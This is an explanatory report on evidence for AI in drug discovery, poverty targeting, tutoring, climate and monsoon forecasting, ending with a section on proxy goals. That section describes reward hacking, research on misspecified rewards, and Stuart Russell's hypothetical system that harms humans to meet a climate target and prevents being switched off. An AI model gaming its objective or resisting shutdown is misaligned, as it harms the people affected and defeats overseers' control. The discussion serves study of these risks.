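Drugs designed with AI had reached the last stage of human trials by the end of 2025. In December, Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, had succeeded in two large trials. Its designers used physics-based simulations as well as machine learning, so it's debatable how much of the credit belongs to AI. AI's role is clearer in Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, where it helped choose both the target protein and the molecule that acts on it. In a trial of 71 people with a deadly disease that scars the lungs, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. The trial was too small and short to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

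Both drugs treat conditions for which patients in rich countries will pay. Work on the diseases of the poor is at an earlier stage. In 2020, for example, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a neural network to identify halicin, a compound that killed tuberculosis bacteria in the laboratory. Many compounds that kill the bacteria in the laboratory later prove ineffective or toxic in people.

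Bill Gates said at Davos in January 2026 that using AI to deliver care was even more important than using it to discover drugs, according to Observer's *Bill Gates and OpenAI Join Forces to Launch A.I. Health Program* (2026). He is probably right about child deaths, most of which are already preventable, but better delivery of existing drugs can't cure malaria or tuberculosis that has become resistant to them.

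## Does AI help people out of poverty?

Giving poor people cash is one of the simplest ways to help them, but a government with little money first has to find out who is poorest. Rich countries can look at tax records, but in poor countries many people grow their own food or work without a formal employer, so the government has no record of what they earn. Researchers have used AI to estimate who is poorest when these records don't exist, and have also tested AI as an adviser or tutor for people in poorer countries.

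### How Togo chose who received cash

In April 2020 the government of Togo, a West African country of about eight million people, launched an emergency programme called Novissi. It paid people roughly $10 every two weeks through their mobile phones. Togo had no register of poor households, so it began with informal workers around the capital, whom it identified from the electoral roll. Later that year it wanted to reach the rural poor, with help from GiveDirectly. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe the system they developed for this:

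1. Satellite images gave an estimate of the wealth of every 2.4 km square in the country. The government used these to pick the poorest 100 of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas.
2. Interviewers phoned about 9,000 mobile subscribers and asked about their households and possessions.
3. A machine learning model compared the answers with roughly 1,000 facts about how each person used the phone, such as where they made calls and how much mobile money they received. It learned which patterns went with poverty.
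4. The model then scored other subscribers from their phone records alone. The programme paid those with the lowest scores, and had enough money for 29% of the people who registered.

Much of what the model learned was where people lived. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the survey's measure of poverty, and a version that used only call locations reached 0.35.

### Better than the alternatives, and still wrong about most poor people

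The exclusion error is the share of poor people whom a programme leaves out. Suppose 30 of 100 households are poor and the government can afford 30 payments. At the error rates Aiken and colleagues found in rural Togo, the results would be roughly as follows.

| Who gets the 30 payments | Poor households paid | Poor households missed | Exclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal workers, Novissi's first rule | 7 | 23 | 78% |
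| Households drawn by lottery | 9 | 21 | 70% |
| People in the poorest cantons | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| Farm workers, the poorest occupation | 12 | 18 | 59% |
| People with the lowest phone scores | 14 | 16 | 53% |

The phone method reaches four more poor households than choosing by canton does, without spending more on payments. But it misses more than half of the poor, and 16 of its 30 payments go to better-off households.

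A good register of households would have done better than phone records. Aiken and colleagues used a national survey to simulate one based on a proxy means test, a formula that estimates how much a household spends from facts such as its size and possessions. It missed 37% of the poor, compared with 50% for phone records, though the 37% probably understates its error because the formula was tested on the same survey used to build it. Even the simple rule of paying farm workers missed slightly fewer than phone records, at 48%. Phone records helped most within poor rural areas, where someone's district or job is a weaker guide to how poor they are.

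The rural figures are also less reliable than they look. The phone survey couldn't measure what people spent, so the researchers used a proxy means test to decide who counted as poor, and that test explained only about half of the variation in spending.

### Who never reached the algorithm

Many people dropped out before the model ranked anyone. About 40% of voters in the eligible areas tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded, so only about 29% were considered. Registering took four attempts on average. Better radio advertising or a simpler form might have helped more poor people than a better algorithm.

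People without phones couldn't receive the money. In a 2018–19 survey, 71% of men in rural Togo owned a phone but only 33% of women did. Aiken and colleagues found that the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men, but they could check this only among households with an active phone number.

A lack of phones matters less in some places. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) covers southern Bangladesh, where only 4% of households had no phone and those households were no poorer than the rest. It compares ways of finding the poorest 21% of households. Phone records identified 32% of them, a proxy means test 52%, and meetings of local residents 26%, not much better than the 21% that a lottery would find. The residents were more likely to choose widows and widowers, though, so some of their apparent errors may reflect a different view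 of who deserves help.

Phone records can still be the best choice because they are cheap. *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) reports that household surveys for proxy means tests have cost between $2.62 and $12 a household. At $5 each, surveying 200,000 households would cost $1 million, which is half the budget of a $2 million programme. The Bangladesh study estimates that phone records would be the best method for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes. Governments can also combine phone records with surveys. In Afghanistan, phone data and survey answers together did better than phone data alone, according to the review *Poverty Mapping* (2026).

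### Predictions that go stale

When the model and the phone records in Togo were about 18 months old, the share of payments that would go to poor people fell by 10–14%, nearly wiping out the method's advantage over choosing poor areas. Proxy means tests also become less accurate over time. *Moving targets* found that across six countries their errors rose by about 1.7 percentage points a year, mostly because families' circumstances changed after the survey. Governments typically wait five to eight years before updating the tests. At that rate, an error of 37% would grow to about 47% after six years.

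Poverty caused by a sudden crisis is harder still to detect. A family that loses its income in a lockdown still has the same roof, schooling and number of children, so a model that relies on these facts predicts no change. Researchers writing on the World Bank's data blog point out that more sophisticated algorithms can't fix this, because the information isn't in the data. Phone use might change faster, but *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (2026) found in four countries that phone use predicts lasting poverty better than temporary hardship. Novissi's model was therefore probably better at finding people who had been poor for years than people whom the pandemic had just made poor.

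### People learn the rules

Some people will make fewer calls if they know that doing so brings them money. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested this with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built an app that monitored phone use and offered rewards of up to 1,000 shillings for using a phone like a certain type of person, such as a high earner. Telling people how the rule for classifying them worked cut the accuracy of ordinary models by 23% on average.

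The researchers then designed a model to account for cheating. They first paid participants to change particular habits, which showed how hard each one was to fake. For example, it is easier to send more texts than to get other people to call you. The new model relied less on habits that were easy to fake and lost only about 8% of its accuracy when people knew the rule.

A government that keeps its rule secret to prevent cheating also makes refusals hard to challenge. A loss of 8% seems acceptable if it lets people see why they were turned down, particularly as other welfare systems have wrongly accused people of fraud. But the experiment lasted only weeks and the prizes were small. People who depend on a monthly payment would have more reason and more time to learn the rule.

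### A business adviser in Kenya

Choosing the right people to receive a payment doesn't make them earn more. An AI adviser might help small business owners in poor countries earn more, since most of them can't afford a consultant.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of such an adviser with 640 Kenyan business owners, from food sellers to car washers. Half could use WhatsApp to ask questions of an assistant based on GPT-4. The trial ran from May to November 2023, and 80% of the owners had never used a generative AI tool before, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

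The trial found no clear effect on average revenue or profit. But businesses that were already struggling did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those that were doing well may have gained more than 15%. Owners in the two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it.

Suppose the AI adviser tells a struggling food seller to cut prices, advertise more or find a cheaper supplier. Cutting prices is easiest, but it could wipe out a thin profit. An experienced owner would be more likely to see this and look for a cheaper supplier instead. So the people who most need advice may be the least able to judge it. This is a serious problem for the idea that AI can replace missing expertise. Penda's clinical officers, who had professional training, more often made the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice.

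A better model might give the food seller fewer bad options, or ask about her profit margin before suggesting anything. But nobody seems to have repeated the trial with a current system, and advice that suits one business could still harm another.

### An AI tutor in Nigeria

Schooling affects poverty more slowly, because a student who learns more at 15 may earn more at 25. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports on a six-week trial at nine state secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in 2024. Students worked in pairs on English exercises with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, in twelve 90-minute sessions after school. Teachers kept them on task and gave them opening prompts that told the AI to act as a tutor and not just hand over answers.

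Students who were offered a place scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on their regular end-of-year English exam, which covered much more than the sessions had. This is a large effect for six weeks, as the median education trial in poorer countries raises test scores by 0.10 standard deviations.

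It is unclear how much of the effect came from the AI, because the comparison group got no extra lessons while the tutored students had up to 18 hours of additional English with a teacher in the room. A third group that spent the same hours with a teacher and a textbook would have shown what Copilot added.

Many students in the trial also did not take the final test. Only 422 of the 657 assigned to the sessions took it, and 337 of the 671 in the comparison group. The researchers still found a benefit after correcting for this. More worryingly, the effect on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when they left out the largest school. They estimated that a full year of sessions would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, but this assumes that students learn as much in the thirtieth week as in the third, which seems unlikely.

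As in the business trial, those who started ahead gained more, in this case students with better marks or from richer families. This may be because some of the poorer students had hardly used a computer before. But weaker students gained too, and a teacher was there to help them.

De Simone and colleagues cite two other tutoring trials that suggest design matters. In Ghana, students who used an AI maths tutor on a phone for an hour a week improved by 0.36 standard deviations more than those without it. In Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot helped students while they had it but could harm their later learning, because they relied on it too much. A version with prompts designed to protect learning did better.

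### Trials under way

Few trials of this kind have been completed, as the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a research network based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, acknowledges in its *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026). In February 2026 J-PAL funded eight new ones through a programme called Project AI Evidence, according to MIT News' *New J-PAL research and policy initiative to test and scale AI innovations*. Google's charitable arm is among the funders.

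One study in Kenya will test a tool that helps teachers find gaps in pupils' learning and adjust their lessons. Another will test whether AI can help career counsellors notice skills that young people, women and people without formal schooling have but don't mention to employers. In India, the charity Pratham is developing a tool to support its method of teaching children according to what they know rather than their age. None of these studies has published results yet. J-PAL had about a dozen projects under way after its second call for proposals, according to *What we heard—and learned—at the India AI Impact Summit*.

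In some completed studies, the effect of AI depended on what officials had the power and the incentive to do. J-PAL's *AI for social good* describes a tool in India that spotted tax fraud more accurately than existing methods. The government collected no more tax, partly because its procedures made it hard for officials to act on the warnings. In Chile, AI-assisted reports on procurement officers' performance made the officers more efficient, but only when their managers could also see the reports.

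### Rich and poor countries

Economic growth has done the most to reduce extreme poverty, so AI's effect on whole economies could matter more than any of these tools. Economists disagree about whether AI will help poor countries catch up with rich ones.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has made the most detailed case that AI won't help people out of poverty. Its working paper *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) modelled the world economy and found that AI could raise growth in rich countries by more than twice as much as in low-income ones. This is partly because people do different kinds of work. The IMF had earlier estimated that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in rich countries but only 26% in low-income countries, where more people farm or work with their hands. If every job in a country produced the same amount, and AI then made the affected jobs 10% more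 productive, output would rise by 6% in rich countries and 2.6% in low-income ones. Rich countries also have better electricity, internet and skills. The paper found that improving these in poor countries would narrow the gap in growth but probably not close it.

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) gave a similar warning in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), a report on Asia and the Pacific. Its title refers to the industrial revolution, when Europe and North America pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. The UNDP fears that AI could end the long period in which poorer countries have been catching up. This could happen through trade, for example. India and the Philippines earn a lot from call centres and office work for foreign companies, and AI can do a growing share of that work.

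The argument that AI could help poor countries catch up is based on their shortage of experts. An AI system that knows some medicine adds little in a city full of doctors, but could add a great deal in a district with none. The same goes for teachers, agronomists and tax inspectors. Using AI also costs far less than training an expert, and a country doesn't have to build its own model to benefit, just as it didn't have to invent the mobile phone.

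The World Bank paper *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu and Wang, 2024) found that middle-income countries already accounted for more than half of visits to the leading AI tools, a high share for the size of their economies. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1%. AI may therefore help middle-income countries such as Brazil and Vietnam catch up while leaving the poorest countries further behind.

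A wider income gap between countries wouldn't necessarily mean more poverty. If average income rises by 10% in a country where it is $50,000 and by 20% in one where it is $1,000, the gap grows from $49,000 to $53,800, even though people in the poorer country are a fifth better off. The greater danger is that a country loses its export jobs before it gains much from AI at home. Cheap medical or farming advice from AI wouldn't replace the wages of a call-centre worker in Manila who supports relatives in a village.

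## Does AI help the climate once its own energy use is counted?

AI directly worsens climate change in a way that it doesn't worsen poverty or disease. It runs in data centres that use electricity, and most of the world's electricity still comes from fossil fuels. Many optimists argue that AI can save far more emissions than it causes, by helping people run power grids and buildings, invent materials and choose policies. It could also help people adapt to the warming already under way.

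### Where the savings might come from

A power grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. Wind and sunshine vary, so grid operators keep other power stations on standby, and better forecasts of tomorrow's wind let them keep fewer. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) cites a DeepMind result that AI could raise the economic value of wind power by 20%. The result comes from the company's own pilot, which measured economic value rather than carbon emissions. A wind farm may get a better price when its operator can commit to its output in advance, even if it produces no more electricity.

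AI has produced some measured energy savings in buildings. Google and DeepMind reported in 2022 that letting an AI system control the cooling at two commercial sites cut energy use by about 9% at one and 13% at the other. For homes, Stern and colleagues support smart thermostats by citing an estimate that British households would avoid 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by turning their heating down by one degree. But that saving comes from keeping the house colder, which people can do by turning the thermostat down by hand.

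It can also be hard to tell how much of a saving is due to AI. Amazon says it has avoided more than 3 million tonnes of packaging since 2015 with an AI tool that picks the best package for each item, but this total includes savings from its other packaging changes.

The savings from new materials are still projections. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has estimated that almost half of the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 will come from technologies that are now prototypes or demonstrations. DeepMind's GNoME system has predicted more than 2 million crystal structures, some of which might be useful in batteries or solar panels. Someone still has to make the material, build a battery from it and sell it for less than existing batteries.

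Evidence that AI has cut emissions by improving policy is weaker still. Researchers have used machine learning to search about 1,500 climate policies in 41 countries for those that reduced emissions most. The results could help a government choose policies, but they won't cut emissions until the government acts. The computer-designed land-use plans are at the same stage, since nobody has tried them on real land.

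### The estimate of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes

The best-known estimate of AI's total effect comes from the same paper. Its lead author is Nicholas Stern, an economist at the London School of Economics who wrote an influential review of climate economics for the British government in 2006. Stern and colleagues estimate that by 2035 AI could cut emissions by the equivalent of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which is about 5.5–9% of what the world emits now. The estimate covers three sectors (all figures are in billions of tonnes):

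| Sector | Emissions in 2023 | What the study assumes AI will do | Saving per year by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 15.3 | Get up to 20% more power from the same solar and wind farms | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | 8.7 | Raise the market share of substitutes from 8–14% to 18–50% | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 3.2 | Increase car sharing, and raise the adoption of electric cars by 25–28 percentage points | 0.5–0.6 |
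| Total | 27.2 | | 3.2–5.4 |

More than half of the highest figure depends on people replacing meat and dairy. For that to happen, AI would have to help make substitutes that taste better and cost no more than the originals in every category within about ten years. Excluding meat and dairy, the estimate falls to 2.3–2.4 billion tonnes.

The researchers predicted adoption by rating how affordable, attractive and accessible each technology would be in 2035, on a five-colour scale from dark red to dark green. They rated each technology twice, once with AI's help and once without it. They then converted the ratings into market shares using an S-shaped curve based on how earlier technologies spread. For example, if they judge that AI will move the taste of vegan cheese from yellow to green, the model predicts that more people will buy it. Nobody has tested their judgements of how AI would affect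 the ratings.

The figure for electricity also looks high. Software can't make the wind blow harder, so much of the extra power would have to come from output that now goes unused because grids can't take it. If a wind farm delivers 100 units and could have delivered 120, a sixth of its potential output is wasted. Few grids waste that much today, though the share tends to rise as countries add solar and wind.

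The study measures savings against a future in which governments keep the climate pledges they have announced. If governments break those pledges, AI might save more because each extra unit of wind power would replace more coal, or it might save less because there would be fewer wind farms for it to improve. The study also leaves out any help that AI gives to polluting industries, such as finding more oil. But it also leaves out savings in all other sectors, such as steel and cement.

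Stern and colleagues object to two earlier reports because neither went through peer review or fully disclosed its methods, and both came from companies that sell AI. One, by Microsoft and the consultancy PwC, claimed that AI could cut global emissions by 1.5–4% by 2030. The other, by Google and Boston Consulting Group, claimed 5–10%. Stern and colleagues' own paper passed peer review, but its data are not public either. Systemiq, a consultancy where six of the eight authors work, holds them, so outsiders can't easily check how the result would change with less hopeful ratings.

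The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of what the world's consumers use. That would avoid about 0.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if the energy saved were all natural gas, or about 1.4 billion if it were all electricity, at 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Either figure is less than half of Stern's lowest estimate, partly because the IEA counts only energy and not meat.

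Even the IEA's saving depends on energy companies using AI much more widely. In its survey of those companies, the biggest barrier was a lack of digital skills. Access to data is another barrier, since policies that make electricity data open cover only 10% of the world's electricity use.

### What data centres emit

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 1.7% of the world total of 28,600 terawatt-hours given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use about 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, and that consumption by AI-focused data centres would triple over the same period.

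A terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours. If data centres use a round 1,000 terawatt-hours and each megawatt-hour causes 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the emissions are:

1,000,000,000 MWh × 0.4 tonnes = 400,000,000 tonnes

That is 0.4 billion tonnes, or about 0.7% of the world's current greenhouse gas emissions. In its April report, the IEA projected slightly less, about 0.35 billion tonnes in 2035. It expected data centres to use almost this much electricity by 2030, so it must expect their electricity to become cleaner. Stern and colleagues estimate 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes in 2035, depending mostly on how quickly AI spreads and how clean the grid is.

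The true figure could be above 0.4 billion, because some American developers who can't get a grid connection quickly are planning their own gas-fired power stations. The IEA expects 15–27 gigawatts of these to supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. The calculation also leaves out the emissions from making the chips and building the data centres.

Ordinary chatbot questions account for little of this. If people replaced every internet search with a simple AI text query, the queries would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. But making a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple query, and these uses are growing fast.

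### Why nobody can simply subtract one from the other

Only part of the 0.4 billion tonnes is due to AI, because data centres also store email, stream films and process bank payments. The savings are also hypothetical, whereas the data centres will emit carbon whether or not people switch to plant-based dairy products. Subtracting 0.4 from Stern's lowest estimate of 3.2 therefore doesn't show that AI will save at least 2.8 billion tonnes a year. An eighth of that estimate would cover emissions of 0.4 billion tonnes, and half would cover 1.6 billion.

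The AI systems that reduce emissions are also mostly different from those that use the most electricity. A program that forecasts wind power is tiny compared with a leading LLM, and a grid operator could use it even if nobody built another large data centre. So the possible savings from wind forecasts are a weak argument for building data centres that will mostly generate text and video.

A further problem is the rebound effect, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper. Suppose AI cuts the fuel used per kilometre of driving by 20%, and people drive 10% further because trips are cheaper. Fuel use falls to 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 of its old level, a saving of 12% instead of 20%. If people drive 25% further, they use as much fuel as before.

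AI itself may be an example. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, but electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. Lower costs probably explain part of that growth, although AI has also become more useful.

Rebound can also affect the whole economy. The IEA estimates that if AI speeds up economic growth, the world could use 1–4% more energy in 2035 than it otherwise would. This could cancel the 3% saving from using AI to improve efficiency. The IEA also finds that energy policies and technologies affect demand much more than AI-driven growth. A richer world could use more energy and still emit less if its electricity is clean.

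Even the most hopeful estimate of the emissions AI could cut is modest compared with what is needed. UNEP's best remaining path requires emissions to fall by about 26 billion tonnes a year by 2035. National pledges would deliver at most about 9 billion of that, and AI would add 5.4 billion by Stern's highest estimate.

### AI weather forecasts and the Indian monsoon

The evidence that AI can help people adapt to climate change is more direct, because anyone can check a weather forecast against the weather. Most AI weather models learn from decades of past observations. They use the present state of the atmosphere to predict its state a few hours later, then use that prediction to make the next one. Conventional models calculate each step from the laws of physics, which requires a supercomputer, whereas some AI models can run on a desktop.

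*Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, from the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, describes an AI weather model from Europe's main forecasting centre. The model beats physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. Cheap forecasts matter most in poor countries. In some of them, tomorrow's forecast is less accurate than a rich country's week-ahead forecast, according to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026).

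In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. Many of these farmers depend on rain and can lose their crop if they sow after the first showers and a dry spell follows. The forecasts were therefore designed to predict the start of lasting rain, defined as a five-day wet spell with no ten-day dry spell in the next 30 days.

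Masiwal and colleagues tested six AI models and a leading physics-based one on past monsoons. Up to 15 days ahead, most came about two days closer to the true date than a forecast that used the average date from past years. At 16–30 days, most did no better than the average. The models were also overconfident, so rain they rated very likely came less often than they predicted.

The paper found no monsoon model that was best on every measure and in every region, and the physics-based model was among the strongest. The Chicago institute makes a stronger claim, that the two AI models chosen for India consistently beat conventional ones. The clearest advantage of AI here was speed, which let the researchers test most of the models on monsoons as far back as 1965.

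Farmers also know whether the monsoon has already arrived, which a historical average ignores. In one region, the average gives only a 9% chance that it will arrive in the week after 26 June, because it has usually arrived by then. If it hasn't, the chance is 42%. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) found that, more than a week ahead, AI models alone weren't reliably better than an average adjusted in this way. The researchers therefore combined the adjusted average with two AI models, and the blend did better than the average or the models alone.

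One measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which squares the gap between a forecast and what happened. If a forecast gives a 70% chance of rain and it rains, the score is 0.3² = 0.09, and lower is better. In 2025 the blend improved on the historical average by about 20%. The average was unusually easy to beat that year, when the monsoon reached southern India eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks. The AI forecasts predicted the pause, during which a farmer who had trusted the early start could have lost a crop.

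The system made one forecast for each area roughly 200 km across. In 7 of the 28 areas that received forecasts, the lasting rains began before the first message arrived.

In May 2026, India's weather service launched its own AI monsoon forecast for 3,196 much smaller areas, with a stated error of four days (Business Standard, *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India*, 2026). *Monsoon 2026 Ends 13% Below Normal, Fourth-Lowest Since 2001* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the rains reached several states seven to ten days late that season. In a separate forecast, the service predicted that the monsoon would reach the southern state of Kerala on 26 May, give or take four days, but it arrived on 4 June. The service doesn't seem to have published accuracy figures for the new local forecasts yet.

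### What farmers do with a forecast

An accurate forecast helps farmers only if they understand it and can act on it. The non-profit Precision Development (PxD) tested the wording of the Indian messages. Farmers understood a probability better when the message also gave it as a ratio, such as "20%, meaning 20 in 100", and they preferred familiar phrases such as "continuous rainy season", according to PxD's *2025 Annual Impact Report* (2026).

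Farmers often change what they do when they receive weather forecasts. They did so in five of the six rigorous randomised trials counted by the Innovation Commission (2025), a body based at the University of Chicago. *The value of forecasts*, by Burlig, Jina and colleagues, describes one of the most detailed trials, which covered 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana in 2022. Farmers in 100 of the villages received a forecast about 40 days before the monsoon. The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute in Germany, not from the AI system that India used in 2025.

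The forecast was for an average monsoon. This was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain and good news for those who had expected it late. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* gives the effects on each group compared with similar farmers who got no forecast:

| | Rain later than the farmer expected | Rain earlier than the farmer expected |
|---|---|---|
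| Land farmed | 22% less | 21% more |
| Farm profit | $341 lower | $493 higher |
| Running a business outside farming | 42% more | 35% less |

The profit figures are imprecise and leave out farmers whose land flooded. Taken at face value, they suggest that farmers whose forecast was bad news earned less from their land than similar farmers who got no forecast and planted more. Those who received bad news may still have been better off, since many turned to other work, and food consumption per person was 7% higher across all the villages that received forecasts.

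The trial took place in a year when the forecast was extremely accurate. Tests on the past fifty years suggest that the forecast is right about 73% of the time, so it would mislead the farmers who trust it roughly one year in four. The trial can't show how much they would lose in the years when it is wrong.

The evidence on the 2025 messages is weaker. IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods* reports that 31–52% of farmers in telephone surveys in two states said they had adjusted their planting. Aitken and colleagues argue that changed decisions are a better test of a forecast than one season's harvest. A farmer who plants cautiously may lose money without having made a mistake, like someone who insures a house that never burns down. But the surveys had no comparison group, and farmers adjust their planting to the rain every year.

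PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomised study of 2,058 farmers in the state of Odisha. Some areas received voice calls as well as text messages, while others received only texts. The study can show whether the calls helped, but not what the forecast achieved, because both groups were sent it.

Michael Kremer, a Nobel Prize-winning economist who co-directs the Chicago forecasting project, says AI forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spends. This is plausible because a text message costs almost nothing, but it is an estimate by someone closely involved, not a result measured in 2025. For comparison, PxD estimates that its main farming advice service in Odisha returns $12–19 per dollar.

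## What goes wrong when a system is given a simplified goal?

A system that chooses actions needs a goal, whereas one that only forecasts the monsoon doesn't need a definition of a good harvest, because farmers decide what to plant. In practice the goal is a proxy objective, which can seem reasonable and still be met in harmful ways. For example, a system given a health ministry's target of fewer recorded child deaths could lower the number by closing a clinic, because deaths that the clinic would have recorded may then go uncounted.

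### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law applies to people as much as to machines. A hospital can shorten its waiting list by making the list harder to join, and a welfare office can meet a savings target by turning away people who qualify.

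Among clinics doing their ordinary work, fewer recorded deaths usually mean better care. But a system that searches for any way to lower the number will also find the unusual cases in which the number falls and care gets worse, and a more capable system will find more of them.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Almost every target is imperfect, so it helps to specify how bad the result must be to count as reward hacking. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) compare the system with a trusted policy, such as the way people already do the job. They call a measure a reasonable proxy if it tends to rise and fall with the real goal while the trusted policy is in use. Reward hacking occurs when a system pursuing that measure serves the real goal worse than the trusted policy did. By this definition, a ministry's flawed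 target does no serious harm as long as children are no worse off than before.

### A machine told to fix the climate

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, has given the best-known example of a badly chosen climate goal. Wells's *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?* reports his description of it on BBC radio. A very intelligent system is told to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level, and works out that "the easiest way is to get rid of all the human beings". If its designers forbid it to kill anyone, it might persuade people to have fewer children and reach the same end more slowly. GoTranscript's *Stuart Russell on AI's Future* records a similar example, in which a machine reverses ocean acidification with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

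The first example is shaky as climate science, because carbon dioxide would stay above its pre-industrial level for thousands of years even if everyone vanished tomorrow. But Russell's point is about goals. People leave most of what they want unsaid because other people already know it. Nobody who asks a colleague to cut emissions adds that everyone should survive. Adding a rule against killing fixes only that omission, and a capable system will look for a plan that the rules don't cover.

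The example also assumes that the system treats one sentence as its entire purpose, that it has enough power to act on the whole world, and that nobody can stop it. If it could only give advice, it would produce a monstrous plan and officials would reject it. The version with fewer children is harder to dismiss, since a system that only talks to people can still change what they want.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has objected that a machine clever enough to subvert human society would also understand the trouble it was causing. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replies that it might understand and carry on anyway, because its goal leaves out the thing being harmed. He points out that a self-driving car doesn't start refusing to go to certain addresses as it gets better. He also expects such a machine to prevent people from switching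 it off, since it can't reach its goal once it is off.

Russell is right that understanding a wish doesn't guarantee acting on it, but his reply applies most directly to a machine that pursues a fixed, written goal. Developers train today's LLMs partly on human judgements of good and bad answers, so the models may learn to aim at some of what people leave unsaid. Researchers need experiments to find out how far this works.

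### Lockdowns in a simulated city

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes an early experiment on what happens when a system with a flawed goal becomes more capable. In one part, an AI system set pandemic restrictions in a simulated city.

The simulator came from Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*. In their main experiments, 1,000 simulated people live in households, go to work or school, and visit shops and hair salons. The program works out who meets whom every hour and who has caught the virus at the end of each day. The government sees only test results and hospital numbers. It can raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions, which runs from 0 to 4. Kompella and colleagues gave it this goal, plus a small penalty for changing the restrictions:

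daily score = −0.4 × max((n − c) / c, 0) − 0.1 × (s / 4)^1.5

Here n is the number of people in critical condition, c is the number the hospital can treat, and s is the level of restrictions. If 15 people are critically ill, the hospital has room for 10 and restrictions are at their strictest, the score is −0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.3.

Even this short formula contains decisions that a voter might question. Nine critically ill people count the same as none, because the first term stays at zero until the hospital is full, and the formula leaves out deaths. Kompella and colleagues call their scale for the cost of restrictions arbitrary and say that real policymakers would need to use real economic costs.

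Pan and colleagues used a version based on data from Austin, Texas. They defined the true goal as a balance of health, economic and political costs, then trained systems on a goal that left out the political cost. They ran similar tests in simulations of motorway traffic and insulin treatment and in an old video game, with nine flawed goals in all. For each flawed goal, they trained neural networks of very different sizes and checked how well each network served the true goal.

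They sorted the flaws into three kinds:

| What is wrong with the goal | Example from traffic | A similar mistake in a health budget |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: it counts the right things but gives one too little importance | Sudden acceleration, which wastes fuel, costs too little | A newborn's death counts half as much as an older child's |
| Concept: it measures something else in place of the real aim | Average speed replaces journey time | Recorded deaths replace deaths |
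| Scope: it measures only some places or times | Only motorways count, so jams move to local streets | Only deaths in cities count |

### Five harmful goals out of nine

With five of the nine goals, larger networks did worse than smaller ones on the true goal, even though they usually scored higher on the goal they were given. The five included the goal that left out the political damage from lockdowns, but not the goal that gave too little weight to health in the same simulator.

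Goals with slightly wrong weights did harm less often than goals that measured the wrong thing. One of the four with wrong weights did harm, compared with three of the four with a wrong concept and the single one with a wrong scope. Nine goals are too few to support a general rule. The researchers also designed all nine to be flawed, so five in nine doesn't show how often real targets fail. One video game goal that had seemed harmless became harmful when training went on for longer.

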